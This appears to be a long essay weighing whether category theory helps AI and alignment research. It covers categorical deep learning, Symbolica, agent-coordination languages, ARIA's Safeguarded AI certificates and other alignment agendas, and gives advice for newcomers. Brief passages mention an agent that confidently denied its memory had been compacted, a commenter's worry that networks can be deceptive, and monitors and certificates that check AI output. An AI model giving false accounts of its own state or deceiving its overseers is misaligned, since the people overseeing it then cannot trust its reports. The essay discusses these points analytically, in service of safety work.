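Pierre R asked the professor's question on a chat server for category theorists in October 2025 and requested recent papers. The professor's example of an essential use of category theory was the classification of Hopf algebras, algebraic structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry, though Pierre R warned that this might misquote her.

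Ryan Wisnesky, who leads a company that applies category theory to data, replied that category theory applies to any compositional system, just as group theory applies to any symmetric one. But he said people often don't have to use it, "simply because of human cleverness". About 20 years earlier, database theorists had worked hard to find out which logic programming languages are closed under composition, without thinking of it as category theory.

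Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, earned its reputation on problems that cleverness alone isn't enough to solve. There are 16 ways to colour the corners of a square black or white, and anyone can check by hand that only six remain if colourings that differ by a rotation count as the same. For a regular polygon with 20 corners, the number is 52,488, which hardly anyone would find without group theory. Wisnesky's answer doesn't identify a problem of this kind in compositional AI systems, though it gives no reason to doubt that they pose some.

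James Deikun answered that hardly any theoretical results of any kind apply to the AI people use, which engineers build by "vibe-guided experimentation". So there are probably no important results that depend on category theory, but that is little evidence about whether there could be. John Baez thought that the value of categories in applied work often lies in software, and that there are theorems, but they often just show that the software makes sense. Another participant suggested looking through the slides from that year's applied category theory conference, but nobody named a theorem.

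### Categorical deep learning

The most ambitious attempt to apply category theory to neural networks grew out of geometric deep learning, which derives network designs from symmetries. Suppose a layer takes an image of two pixels and returns another, and the designer wants swapping the input pixels to swap the output pixels. If the input pixels are x and y, a general linear layer outputs ax + by and cx + dy, so it has four weights. Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for every image only if a = d and b = c, which leaves two independent weights. The same argument with shifts instead of swaps yields the convolutional layers in image classifiers.

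Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that symmetries are reversible but many computational steps are not. For example, a function that sums a list of numbers has to respect the step of adding an item to the front of the list. It must return 0 for the empty list, and the first item plus the sum of the rest for any other list. A simple recurrent neural network works the same way, with a trained unit in place of addition. Gavranović and colleagues show that the pixel condition and the list condition are both commuting squares of one general type. They also describe weight sharing as copying a parameter and using it in several places.

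This is good work of the middle grade because it puts symmetry, data structures and several known network designs into one framework. But category theory wasn't the only route to the idea. Gavranović and colleagues credit Christopher Olah with conjecturing the link to lists and trees in 2015, using the language of functional programming.

The paper's claims about new designs are hypotheses and hopes. It suggests that networks could learn to produce verifiably correct arguments or code, and that designers might eventually specify which kinds of argument a network can use to reach its conclusions. Being able to specify this would matter a great deal for safety, but the paper doesn't show how.

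Later papers contain more theorems. In *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025), Maruyama proves that networks designed to respect the structure of a suitable category can approximate any continuous transformation that respects it. The theorem covers symmetries, ordered collections, graphs and some more complicated structures. Other researchers had already proved special cases. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) lists two from 2020, one for groups in general and one for reordering the items in a set. Maruyama's theorem is perhaps the closest categorical deep learning has come to the highest grade, since it may settle cases that nobody had proved separately. But approximation theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the network may still behave badly on inputs unlike its training data.

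*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) proves a one-to-one correspondence between a class of logical theories and the networks that obey them by design. This could help with propositional logic, whose laws are simple and universally accepted. But to build a harmless network this way, a designer would first need a logical theory of harmlessness.

*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) mostly gives new names to existing ideas. It describes transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned from one task on another, as a pullback. For sets, a pullback is the set of pairs, one element from each set, that match in some respect, such as a video frame and a sound clip with the same timestamp. The paper's main claim about performance, that networks do about equally well on new data if their training paths can be deformed into each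 other, is a conjecture.

### What became of Symbolica

Investors have already funded categorical deep learning. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded Symbolica with $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla. By April 2024 the company was promising a new kind of architecture that would improve on transformers, the design behind today's language models, according to Fortune (2024).

Gavranović and Lessard led Symbolica's research on category theory. In a comment under Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), they explained that the company had started with a method based on rewriting hypergraphs, which turned out not to be viable, and had switched to categorical deep learning about five months earlier. Symbolica then raised $31 million, though they said that separate progress on a text model had also helped persuade investors.

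The arrangement didn't last. According to *Category Theorists in AI*, Morgan still preferred hypergraphs and kept disagreeing with the category theorists. Morgan fired some of them, and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing what happened, so outsiders can't tell how far the mathematics had progressed. This makes the episode weak evidence for or against category theory.

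Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* still describes a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture", intended to write provably correct programs, but says the company has not yet solved the general problem. Symbolica's best-known result came from a different product, Agentica, a framework for building agents. In March 2026 the company reported that Agentica scored 36% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents handle unfamiliar tasks. The underlying language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.2% when it only reasoned step by step. Because Agentica was using a language model, its score can't show that the non-LLM architecture works.

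### Mahadevan's functors

Sridhar Mahadevan of Adobe Research and the University of Massachusetts wants to rebuild all of AI on categories. *Rethinking AI* (Mahadevan, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, proposes extending functors instead of approximating functions. It lists functors for clustering, backpropagation, causal models, language models and reinforcement learning. Most of these restate familiar methods, but the clustering functor is more interesting.

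Clustering means sorting points into groups according to the distances between them. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proved that no method can meet three reasonable conditions:

- Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- Every possible grouping results from some set of distances.
- Moving points closer together within groups, and further apart between groups, doesn't change the groups.

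Mahadevan writes that Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli resolved this impossibility by treating clustering as a functor. Kleinberg's theorem still holds, but they replaced its conditions. If clustering is a functor, then any map that never increases a distance must keep grouped points together. One method that meets this requirement is to link any two points at most 2 apart and group all points joined by a chain of links. Points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line then form the groups {0, 1} and {5}. Moving points closer together can merge groups but never split them. Multiplying the distances by 10 puts each point in its own group, so the method fails Kleinberg's first condition.

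Carlsson and Mémoli also proved that, under suitable assumptions, essentially only methods of this type remain. This is the best candidate for the highest grade on Mahadevan's list, because the condition that turned an impossibility theorem into a uniqueness theorem came from category theory. But the condition can be stated in one sentence without categories, and the result is about a statistical tool, not anything like an agent.

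Mahadevan's other strong example is UMAP, a popular program for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. Adjoint functors helped its inventors design it, but a programmer could write it without knowing what an adjunction is, because the program builds a graph of nearby points and arranges them on the page.

Mahadevan's own proposal relies on Kan extensions, which are universal ways to extend a functor to a larger category. A finite set of examples never determines a unique function, whereas a functor has two canonical extensions, called left and right. These can differ. Suppose a model scored 20 on a test after one day of training and 60 after three days, and its score never falls. The left Kan extension gives the lowest possible score for day two, 20, and the right gives the highest, 60. The true score could be anywhere in that range, so predicting 40 requires an extra assumption, as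 in ordinary machine learning.

Mahadevan's ICML tutorial, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (2026), treats attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different words, as a left Kan extension, and diffusion, which generates data by gradually removing noise, as a right one. This organises the techniques, but doesn't by itself show that a model built this way would be easier to trust.

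The tutorial also reports practical results for Lasko, a method that improves AI agents' written instructions by first testing the pairs of edits whose effect depends on their order. In a benchmark with 160 edits, Lasko got a perfect score with 168 trials, while testing every ordered pair would have taken 25,441. In a smaller benchmark, a search that considered one edit at a time scored zero. But Lasko measures order-dependence with Lie brackets, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century, before category theory existed. Finding out what category theory adds would require comparing Lasko with a program that uses the same brackets without categories.

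### Waites's language for agents

*A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) offers a test of Baez's claim about software. It presents plumbing, a working language for connecting AI agents. The objects of its category are typed channels, such as streams of text or whole numbers, and the arrows are processes that turn some channels into others. The compiler rejects any program that connects an output to an input of a different type, and it can detect some deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other forever. These checks can save money, because a badly connected team of agents may fail only after running up a large bill.

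In one example, three agents write a cover letter for a job application. A composer drafts it from a CV and notes, a checker looks for false statements, and then a critic, which isn't supposed to see the source material, scores how compelling the letter is. Letters that fail the check or score below 85 go back to the composer. Waites describes this in a few lines and argues that the types keep the source material from the critic without any instruction in a prompt.

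This is better than asking a model not to look, but the compiler checks only the form of the messages and where they go, not what they reveal. The checker's message to the critic includes a commentary, which can be any text. If the checker quotes the CV there, the critic sees part of the source material even though the program is correctly typed.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) handles a more complicated case. When an agent's memory is nearly full, a second agent pauses it, asks for its memory, replaces that with a summary and lets it resume. Each step must wait until the previous one is acknowledged. Waites writes this protocol in eight lines, and a functor translates it into a network of channels that would be tedious to connect by hand. The functor can translate every instruction in the protocol language, so it works for other protocols too. This closely matches what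 Baez described, since the mathematics shows that the software makes sense.

The protocol worked, but when Waites asked the agent whether anyone had compacted its memory, it said no. The agent could see the summary but confidently invented another explanation for it. Waites fixed this by adding a line telling the agent how many times its memory had been compacted. Type checking had not caught the false answer, and the fix required no category theory.

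Plumbing supports a modest version of the software claim. Category theory gave Waites a small set of operations that fit together and a reliable way to translate protocols into them. But programming language researchers had already developed such typed protocols from the theory of communicating processes, and Waites gives no figures comparing plumbing's costs or failures with those of other frameworks. Waites also thinks modelling an agent as a lens would be formally correct but "the wrong level of abstraction for engineering", so people who want to build such systems may have little use for the lenses that theorists recommend.

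### Two catalogues of agents

Some theorists want to classify agents rather than run them. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), whose framework for comparing designs of artificial general intelligence was discussed earlier for its safety certificates, define an architecture as a blueprint. It specifies an agent's modules and how they connect, but not the algorithm inside each one. They compare it to a car assembly line, where the axle has to go on before the wheels whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts. In their category, the objects are architectures and the arrows are translations between them.

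One category-theory research programme covers several agent designs, including reinforcement learning and AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. If it succeeds, theorists might be able to show that a guarantee proved for one type of agent also holds for another. So far it deals mainly with the designs themselves and leaves most of the work on how agents behave in their environments for later.

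*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) defines categories of transformers, agents and workflows. One theorem identifies which workflows people can build just by putting tasks in sequence or side by side. Suppose a review requires a draft, and a report requires both the draft and a web search. Building this workflow that way always adds an unnecessary delay, such as making the review wait for the search. The theorem shows that this pattern of four tasks, which looks like the letter N, is the only obstacle. The result is useful, but Wang takes it from earlier work on concurrent processes. Neither catalogue belongs above the middle grade until it produces a guarantee that someone wanted and couldn't get otherwise.

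### Algebraic geometry and programming languages

Algebraic geometry has an example of the highest grade. In 1949 André Weil published conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. A reader can understand them without category theory. Grothendieck and his collaborators developed étale cohomology to prove them, and its definition replaces the open regions of a space with arrows in a category. Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last and hardest conjecture in the early 1970s. Bernard Dwork had proved one of the others in 1960 by different methods, so category theory wasn't essential to every part, but it was central to Deligne's proof.

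Category theorists have not yet done anything comparable for AI. The theorem about controllers and internal models is valuable, as are the main results on Cartesian frames, but a patient reader can prove them all with sets.

Programming languages are a more encouraging comparison. In the late 1980s Eugenio Moggi used monads to give a uniform account of features such as errors, randomness and changing memory. The designers of Haskell adopted monads, and many programmers now use them without knowing the theory. A post from the CyberCat Institute (2026) applies the same approach to backpropagation, extending it to programs that pass functions to other functions. The post describes its method as "not new", but derives it from a universal property of a category of lenses. Such a derivation can show a designer which features will work well together, but it doesn't necessarily make the language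 easy to build. In *Poly is difficult, but rewarding* (2026), a talk about a language whose functions are all lenses, the speaker describes being stuck for years because lenses were hard to program with.

Language designers also have an advantage over AI researchers because they decide what each part of a language means. They can choose meanings that compose, so the laws hold by design. Nobody chooses what each part of a trained network means, so category theory is more likely to help with the software around a model, such as Waites's channels or the verification tools that Safeguarded AI is developing, than with the model itself.

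### Whether the subject is too young to judge

Advocates can reply that this work has barely begun. Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras published their account of backpropagation as a functor in 2019, and the position paper on categorical deep learning appeared only in 2024. Weil's conjectures took about 25 years to prove, even though some of the world's best mathematicians worked on them.

Suppose a newcomer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that category theory will eventually prove something important about AI. Suppose also that, even if it will, there was an 80% chance that it would not have done so by now. The absence of results should then lower the newcomer's estimate only to about 44%, so the advocates are right that this absence is weak evidence.

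However, one could give the same reply for any new application of mathematics, so it can't be a reason to choose category theory in particular. The reply is also about what category theory will eventually achieve, whereas a newcomer with six months to study needs to know how likely they are to use it in the next few years. A specialist might reasonably choose a field that takes 25 years to produce its first major theorem, but it might be a poor choice for someone who wants to contribute soon.

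The reply is weakest in agent foundations. Deikun argued that theory of any kind rarely applies to the AI people use in practice, but agent foundations researchers don't need their theorems to apply to current systems. Helm was recommending category theory to them by 2013. Since then, theorists working mainly with probability and sets have produced natural latents and factored space models.

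## Which research agendas need it

Category theory is much more central to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), than to agent foundations. Whether to learn it is therefore a different choice for a newcomer who wants to work on Safeguarded AI than for one drawn to learning theory or logic, though the programme has changed a lot since it began.

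### Model, specification and certificate

AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, proposes to close this gap with three kinds of formal object. A model describes how a system behaves. A specification defines which behaviours are acceptable. A certificate is evidence that the system meets its specification, in a form that a small trusted program can check.

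Suppose an AI designs the drain for a 100-litre water tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the model, half the water drains away each minute and then up to 40 litres flow in. The certificate can be the number 80, with the claim that a tank that starts with at most 80 litres always has at most 80. To check the claim, we halve 80 and add 40, which gives 80 again. This arithmetic covers every possible pattern of inflow for all time, which no amount of testing could do.

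In harder cases, finding the certificate may take an enormous search, but checking it should still take little computation. The programme would therefore use AI for the search, since nobody has to trust the AI if they can check its result. For a neural network that controls a power grid, writing a certificate by hand may be hopeless, so Ammann suggests training a certificate instead. Specifications can also involve probability, for example by limiting the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

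None of this requires a theory of what happens inside the AI. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, John Baez compares the AI to a genie and the programme to the design of its box, which lets an answer out only after checking it. A commenter, Alex, objected that neural networks can be deceptive, so filtering their output isn't enough without a theory of the networks themselves. The objection has some force in the tank example. If 60 litres can flow in, the proof is still valid, but the model it relies on is wrong, and an AI that helped write that model could have introduced the mistake. Ammann accepts that people will have to audit specifications and assumptions very carefully. The thesis includes plans for tools to help them, and for monitors that compare the running system with its model.

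### Why the thesis bets on category theory

A power grid combines continuous physics, on-off switches, random demand and perhaps a neural controller. Engineers model each in a separate language, such as differential equations, Markov processes or Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places, as parts move through a factory). Ammann argues that building the tools around any one of these languages would limit what the programme could model. The aim is a common language for expressing and combining all the others.

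The thesis proposes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" for this language, on the grounds that circuits, Petri nets, string diagrams and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related under specific rules. Ammann expects this common form to let one system represent them all and to make it possible to reason about their combinations. The thesis compares this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL databases.

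The programme is betting that one framework can handle all the notations efficiently. Many of them are diagrams, but that doesn't show that one framework will work. Category theory is only one of five sources that Ammann lists for the software infrastructure, along with distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. Most of the certificates come from control theory and program verification. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, commented under Baez's post that much of the category theorists' part consists of putting existing methods together, and that the innovation is mostly in doing it all at once. Although this work doesn't prove anything previously out of reach, the people who do it need category theory every day, because their job is to organise those methods.

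### The double operadic theory of systems

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the programme's main categorical theory, the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026) introduces the theory through interfaces, interactions and systems. A water tank's interface is the water flowing in and out. An interaction is a plan for connecting interfaces, such as "drain the first tank into the second". The system is the tank itself, with its water level and the rule for how the level changes. Applying the plan to two tanks gives a new system with its own interface, which can be part of a larger system.

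The tank is also a lens. Its forward map sends the water level x to the outflow, x/2, and its backward map sends x and the inflow u to the new level, x/2 + u. Systems like this, whose output depends only on their current state, are called Moore machines. Libkind and Myers cover them along with systems that share variables and systems that plug together at ports.

Certificates can compose too. Suppose a tank holding at most 80 litres is guaranteed to release at most 40 litres a minute if its inflow is at most 40 litres a minute. In a row of such tanks, each one's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, so a row of any length is safe and nobody has to analyse it as a whole. But suppose there are only two tanks, and a pump returns the second tank's outflow to the first, which also collects 10 litres of rain a minute. Up to 50 litres a minute could then reach the first tank, so its assumption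 fails. Because water never leaves the loop, the total rises by 10 litres a minute until a tank overflows.

David Jaz Myers and Capucci develop this kind of reasoning, from assumptions to guarantees, within DOTS in a paper listed on the ACT 2026 programme. In their framework, both the systems and the wiring between them need certificates. The same construction covers ordinary Moore machines, decision problems in which an agent can't see the whole state, and differential equations with inputs. Engineers already reasoned this way in some of these settings, so the gain is a single method that adapts to each.

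"Operadic" refers to operations that take several inputs, as a wiring plan takes several systems. "Double" refers to double categories, which have two kinds of arrows between the same objects and squares that relate them. In DOTS, the objects are interfaces, the "loose" arrows are interactions, and the "tight" arrows are maps that compare or simplify. The squares record when simplifying is compatible with connecting, much as in Wentworth's pot of water. Joe Moeller and Aaron Ames, also at ACT 2026, treat one kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, as a map from a system to a simpler one known to be stable. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system runs.

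Myers, in *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, describes the wider aim as designing complex systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying and checking for desirable behaviour, all compositionally. The foundations are still changing. When three plans run in sequence, the two ways of bracketing them usually give equivalent but not identical results. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, say that Myers's earlier work used the wrong kind of functor for this, and spend about 80 pages developing a better one. They conjecture, but don't prove, that part of their new theory is equivalent to the approach Libkind and Myers took in the meantime.

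DOTS uses category theory well beyond a first course. Nachmany rates the talk at "40% technical-level" and expects the audience to know double categories, monoidal categories and several special kinds of functor. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) says that *Seven Sketches*, the usual introduction to applied category theory, needs updating to include double categories. Someone who had done every exercise in that book would still have a lot to learn before contributing to DOTS.

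### How the plan changed

Under the original plan, theorists would design the languages, machine learning teams would train AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as supply chains. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine learning part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work went to tooling instead.

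In early 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor.

The extra money for tooling didn't create more room for theorists. Baez's blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025) reports that Myers was originally supposed to integrate the formalisms of many teams, a huge job. The programme then released all but a few of these teams from the main project, leaving them free to work on whatever they liked. That left software for programming with categorical concepts, DOTS, and some example applications. Baez's account is second-hand, since he chose not to join the programme, and he apologised in advance for any errors.

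Release from the main project probably didn't mean losing a grant, since ARIA says the change of director altered no tooling contracts. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed. The closed ones included Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory and Fabio Zanasi's on string diagrams for probabilistic processes. Five of those 11 active projects had category theory or one of its concepts in the title. Others were about logic, Petri nets and certificates for random processes, so even the theory side of this programme isn't only for category theorists.

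New funding since May 2026 has gone to cybersecurity. A call that closed on 1 July invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to test them by attacking them. ARIA later offered rolling funding for the building and verification work, and in early December its *Opportunity seeds* still listed the programme's funding as open.

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were also supposed to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026 on how the whole setup works. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. In August, Nachmany's next steps still included worked examples of certificates for particular Moore machines, a demonstration that these certificates hold exactly when the desired property does, and literature that explains the full procedure. For now, anyone who wants to learn DOTS has to piece it together from research papers, slides and an unpublished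 book Myers wrote in 2023.

### Looking for work on the programme

The hope of a new grant from Safeguarded AI isn't a good reason for a newcomer to learn category theory. ARIA has allocated all the money for tooling, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Someone who studied for six months from December 2026 would have about half a year left. Ammann is considering another call for proposals in 2027, but it would fund applications rather than tooling. For the cybersecurity work, experience with proof assistants and secure software is likely to matter more than double categories.

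That leaves joining an existing team. In the earlier model, learning category theory was the better choice only if the chance of using it was above 36%, and someone about to join a team that uses it every day had a 90% chance of doing so. A person who only hopes to join, and would have no use for it elsewhere, therefore needs a better than 40% chance of getting the job. Few people without an offer or a supervisor in the field can be that confident.

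Category theory could still be useful after 2027. The tools will be open source by default, and Ammann hopes other people will build the most important applications once the programme is over. The mathematics also has uses outside AI. Baez helped develop methods for combining systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, and that work was one of the inspirations for DOTS. A category theorist who can't find a job in AI safety might find one there, although this won't help someone whose goal is alignment.

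Newcomers would learn more about whether the work appeals to them from an evening with each of three examples than from the first chapter of Mac Lane. The first is CatColab, the Topos Institute's category-based software for building models, which the institute demonstrated at the 2025 meeting. The other two are in a notebook for the programme hosted by Ink & Switch. Its first post starts from an ordinary Petri net and adds features one at a time until the net can represent a gas supply chain, a truck fleet or a semiconductor factory. Another post introduces alifib, an experimental language in which the programs are diagrams.

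### Agendas with other mathematical cores

Most other agendas in alignment theory rely mainly on different mathematics. The last column of this table is a judgement about what a beginner needs in the first year.

| Agenda | What to learn first | Category theory needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Probability, learning theory, convex sets | Recognition at most |
| Natural latents | Probability, information theory | None |
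| Singular learning theory | Bayesian statistics, some geometry | None |
| Decision theory | Probability, causal models, game theory | None |
| Logical induction | Logic, computability, probability | None |

**Infra-Bayesianism** is the part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda that deals with environments too complicated for the agent to model. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to believe when the agent is much smaller than its environment. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every second digit will be 0", which leaves the other digits unspecified.

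In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the option with the best worst-case expected payoff. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time, and it wins 10 points for guessing the next flip correctly. Guessing heads guarantees an expected 4 points, and guessing tails guarantees an expected 3. If the agent chooses its guess by flipping its own fair coin, it guarantees an expected 5, whatever the first coin's bias. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which has a single probability for heads, never gains by randomising like this.

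The full definition attaches an extra number to each member of the set, to keep track of payoffs in situations that the evidence has ruled out. Without this number, an agent could make a plan, see what it expected, and then want to abandon the plan.

Category theory becomes relevant when one uncertain process feeds into another, because theorists then need a rule for composing sets of distributions. Computer scientists have used category theory to study such rules for programs that mix chance with choices nobody controls. In its thesis, Safeguarded AI also calls for a framework that covers both ordinary probability and uncertainty without definite probabilities, and an early project in *Category Theorists in AI* planned to connect its categorical setting for probability with imprecise probability.

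Students of infra-Bayesianism shouldn't start with category theory, however. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) posted on a chat server for category theorists about a job writing infra-Bayesian teaching materials, and began the post with the label "Not category theory". Rogers still thought people with categorical training might spot flaws in infra-Bayesianism's abstractions. This fits Kosoy's own reading list, which includes selected chapters of Mac Lane but much more probability and learning theory.

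Given a **natural latent**, such as the coin's bias in the earlier example, two observations are at least approximately independent (mediation), and either observation alone at least approximately reveals the latent (redundancy). For an exact example, suppose someone picks French or German at random and then picks two pages, independently of each other, from a library's books in that language. The language is a natural latent for the two pages because either page reveals it and, once we know it, reading one page tells us nothing more about the other.

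The main theorem concerns an agent that describes the library with a different variable, M. Suppose the two pages are independent given M. Then M must determine the language. If some value of M left both languages possible, reading the first page would reveal the language and so change what we expected of the second, which contradicts independence. Any agent that can fully explain the link between the pages must therefore have the concept of their language, at least implicitly. This matters for alignment because people want to know when an AI's concepts include their own.

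A category theorist will recognize a universal property here. We can draw an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first determines the second. By the theorem, every variable that mediates between the pages has an arrow to the natural latent, and the natural latent has an arrow to everything that each page reveals by itself. Two natural latents for the same pages must therefore determine each other, just as two products of the same sets are isomorphic. This is a good way to remember the result, but the proof uses only probability theory, and Wentworth's study guide is still sensible preparation for it.

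**Singular learning theory**, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses geometry to study Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks towards 0, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a small λ means many settings are nearly optimal.

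Models with the same number of parameters can have different learning coefficients. For example, two models might each have parameters a and b between −1 and 1. The first has loss a² + b², so its only optimum is the point where both parameters are 0. The second has loss (ab)², so it is optimal whenever either parameter is 0. About 0.008% of the first model's settings have a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum, compared with 5.6% of the second's. The first model's learning coefficient is 1, and the second's is 1/2.

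With n training examples, Bayesian learning in effect adds a penalty of about λ ln n to the total loss of a solution. For 1,000 examples, reducing λ by 1/2 lowers the penalty by about 3.5 units of loss. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well can therefore have very different probabilities. Alignment researchers hope estimates of λ will help them tell what sort of solution a network has learned. Engineers don't train networks by exact Bayesian learning, so the usefulness of these results depends on how closely ordinary training resembles it.

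To calculate λ in general, Watanabe uses a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka that lets geometers untangle places where a shape crosses itself, such as the point where a and b are both 0 in the second model. Modern algebraic geometers rely heavily on category theory, so someone who wants to prove new theorems about singularities may well end up learning it. A beginner doesn't need to, because Watanabe's 2009 textbook includes chapters on the geometry it uses.

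**Decision theory** has several rival definitions of a good choice. The one most particular to alignment theory is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff under its original beliefs and sticks to it whatever it later observes. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 coins. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 coins if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 coins on average, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on seeing tails will refuse, because it can no longer gain anything by paying.

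Category theorists are contributing to the older dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. At ACT 2026, Elena Di Lavore, Mario Román and Márk Széles described observation and intervention as different bracketings of one composite. Newcomers can follow the difference with school probability. Suppose half of a population has a gene, and 80% of people with the gene smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. If we discard the non-smokers and then rescale the remaining population as a whole, 80% have the gene, which is the right answer for someone who observes smoking. If we instead rescale each group to its original size after discarding its non-smokers, everybody smokes and the share with the gene stays at 50%, which is the right answer for an intervention.

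Since the bracketing matters, the composition isn't associative and these processes don't form a category. The three researchers call the structure a magmoid. People trained in category theory could see at once which axiom fails and what remains true without it. This is a good example of what the training can do, though it doesn't settle which answer an agent should act on.

**Logical induction** is a theory of how to hold reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and two others published it in 2016. They treat beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The beliefs count as a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

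Suppose a fast program can list an endless series of provable statements, and the market keeps pricing them at 0.6. A trader could buy one share in a statement, wait for the proof, collect 1, and then move on to the next statement. It would make 0.4 each time, so its total profit would grow without limit, and it would never have more than 0.6 at risk. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 1 for statements in the series, even before anyone has proved them.

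Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that such prices exist. Riehl proves the theorem for the disc with a functor, but readers of the logical induction paper only need to know what the theorem states. Logic and computability are much more useful preparation.

Some of the newer openings are also in these other fields. Posts listed under Dellago announce AIXI Labs, a safety organisation focused on algorithmic information theory and reinforcement learning, and Principia, a London project on how machine learning systems represent data and generalise. Principia was hiring two or three research fellows for six months.

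### Where agent foundations is heading

The best evidence about the near future of agent foundations comes from one small event, Agent Foundations 2026, which Iliad held for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University from 2 to 6 March. Its topic list leaves out category theory. On 5 March, however, Jonty Male remarked to Moby-Dick on the growing use of applied category theory and mentioned papers under discussion at "the current conference", which the dates suggest was the same event.

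The two can be reconciled. Iliad published the list three months before the conference to attract applicants, and it consists mostly of questions and research areas, not techniques. Probability is also missing, though hardly anyone could follow the conference without it. The omission of category theory therefore shows that this community doesn't treat it as a topic in its own right, but some people there may still use it.

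Male's remark is one person's impression, posted on a server for category theorists, where people who use the subject are bound to be overrepresented. Male gave no figures, and a rare tool can become much more common and still be rare. But Male counted infra-Bayesianism among the areas where categorical tools are spreading, four years after Rogers labelled it "Not category theory" on the same server, which is at least consistent with a real change.

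Category theorists are also moving towards questions about agents. At ACT 2026, Nathaniel Virgo, Capucci and two colleagues extended their good regulator theorem to explain why a successful controller should have beliefs about its environment. The good joint states form a set of pairs of controller and environment states. Such a set contains the same information as a function from controller states to sets of environment states, and those sets are the beliefs. With two controller states and three environment states, there are 2⁶ = 64 sets of pairs and 8² = 64 such functions. This is currying again, and Virgo and colleagues prove that it respects how both systems change over time. They conclude that the ability to do the task and the map from states to beliefs are, in a precise sense, the same thing.

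If more work like this appears, people reading about agents will regularly need to recognize universal properties and commuting squares. Someone entering agent foundations now should probably spend about 20 hours learning to do that, after learning probability well. The case for spending several hundred hours depends on getting a place in a group that already works this way, and as of late 2026 most of those groups are in or near Safeguarded AI.

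## How background, time and AI tools change the answer

Two people planning to work on the same research agenda can need different advice if one already knows half of the mathematics and the other expects to have only a year. AI systems that prove theorems have also changed what either can get from a textbook.

### Five newcomers

Nobody has measured how long people with different backgrounds take to learn category theory. The hours in this table are guesses based on course lengths and on how much of the preparation each person has already done. The last column is also a judgement.

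| Newcomer | Hours to recognize the main ideas | Hours to use one part | What to study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematician who knows the subject | 0 | 0 to 20 | One research agenda, and probability if it is missing |
| Functional programmer | 10 | 50 | Proof and probability |
| Machine-learning engineer | 20 | 80 | Proof, learning theory and causal models |
| Statistician or physicist | 10 | 30 to 50 | Logic and game theory |
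| Philosopher with little mathematics | 30 | 200 | Logic, probability and proof |

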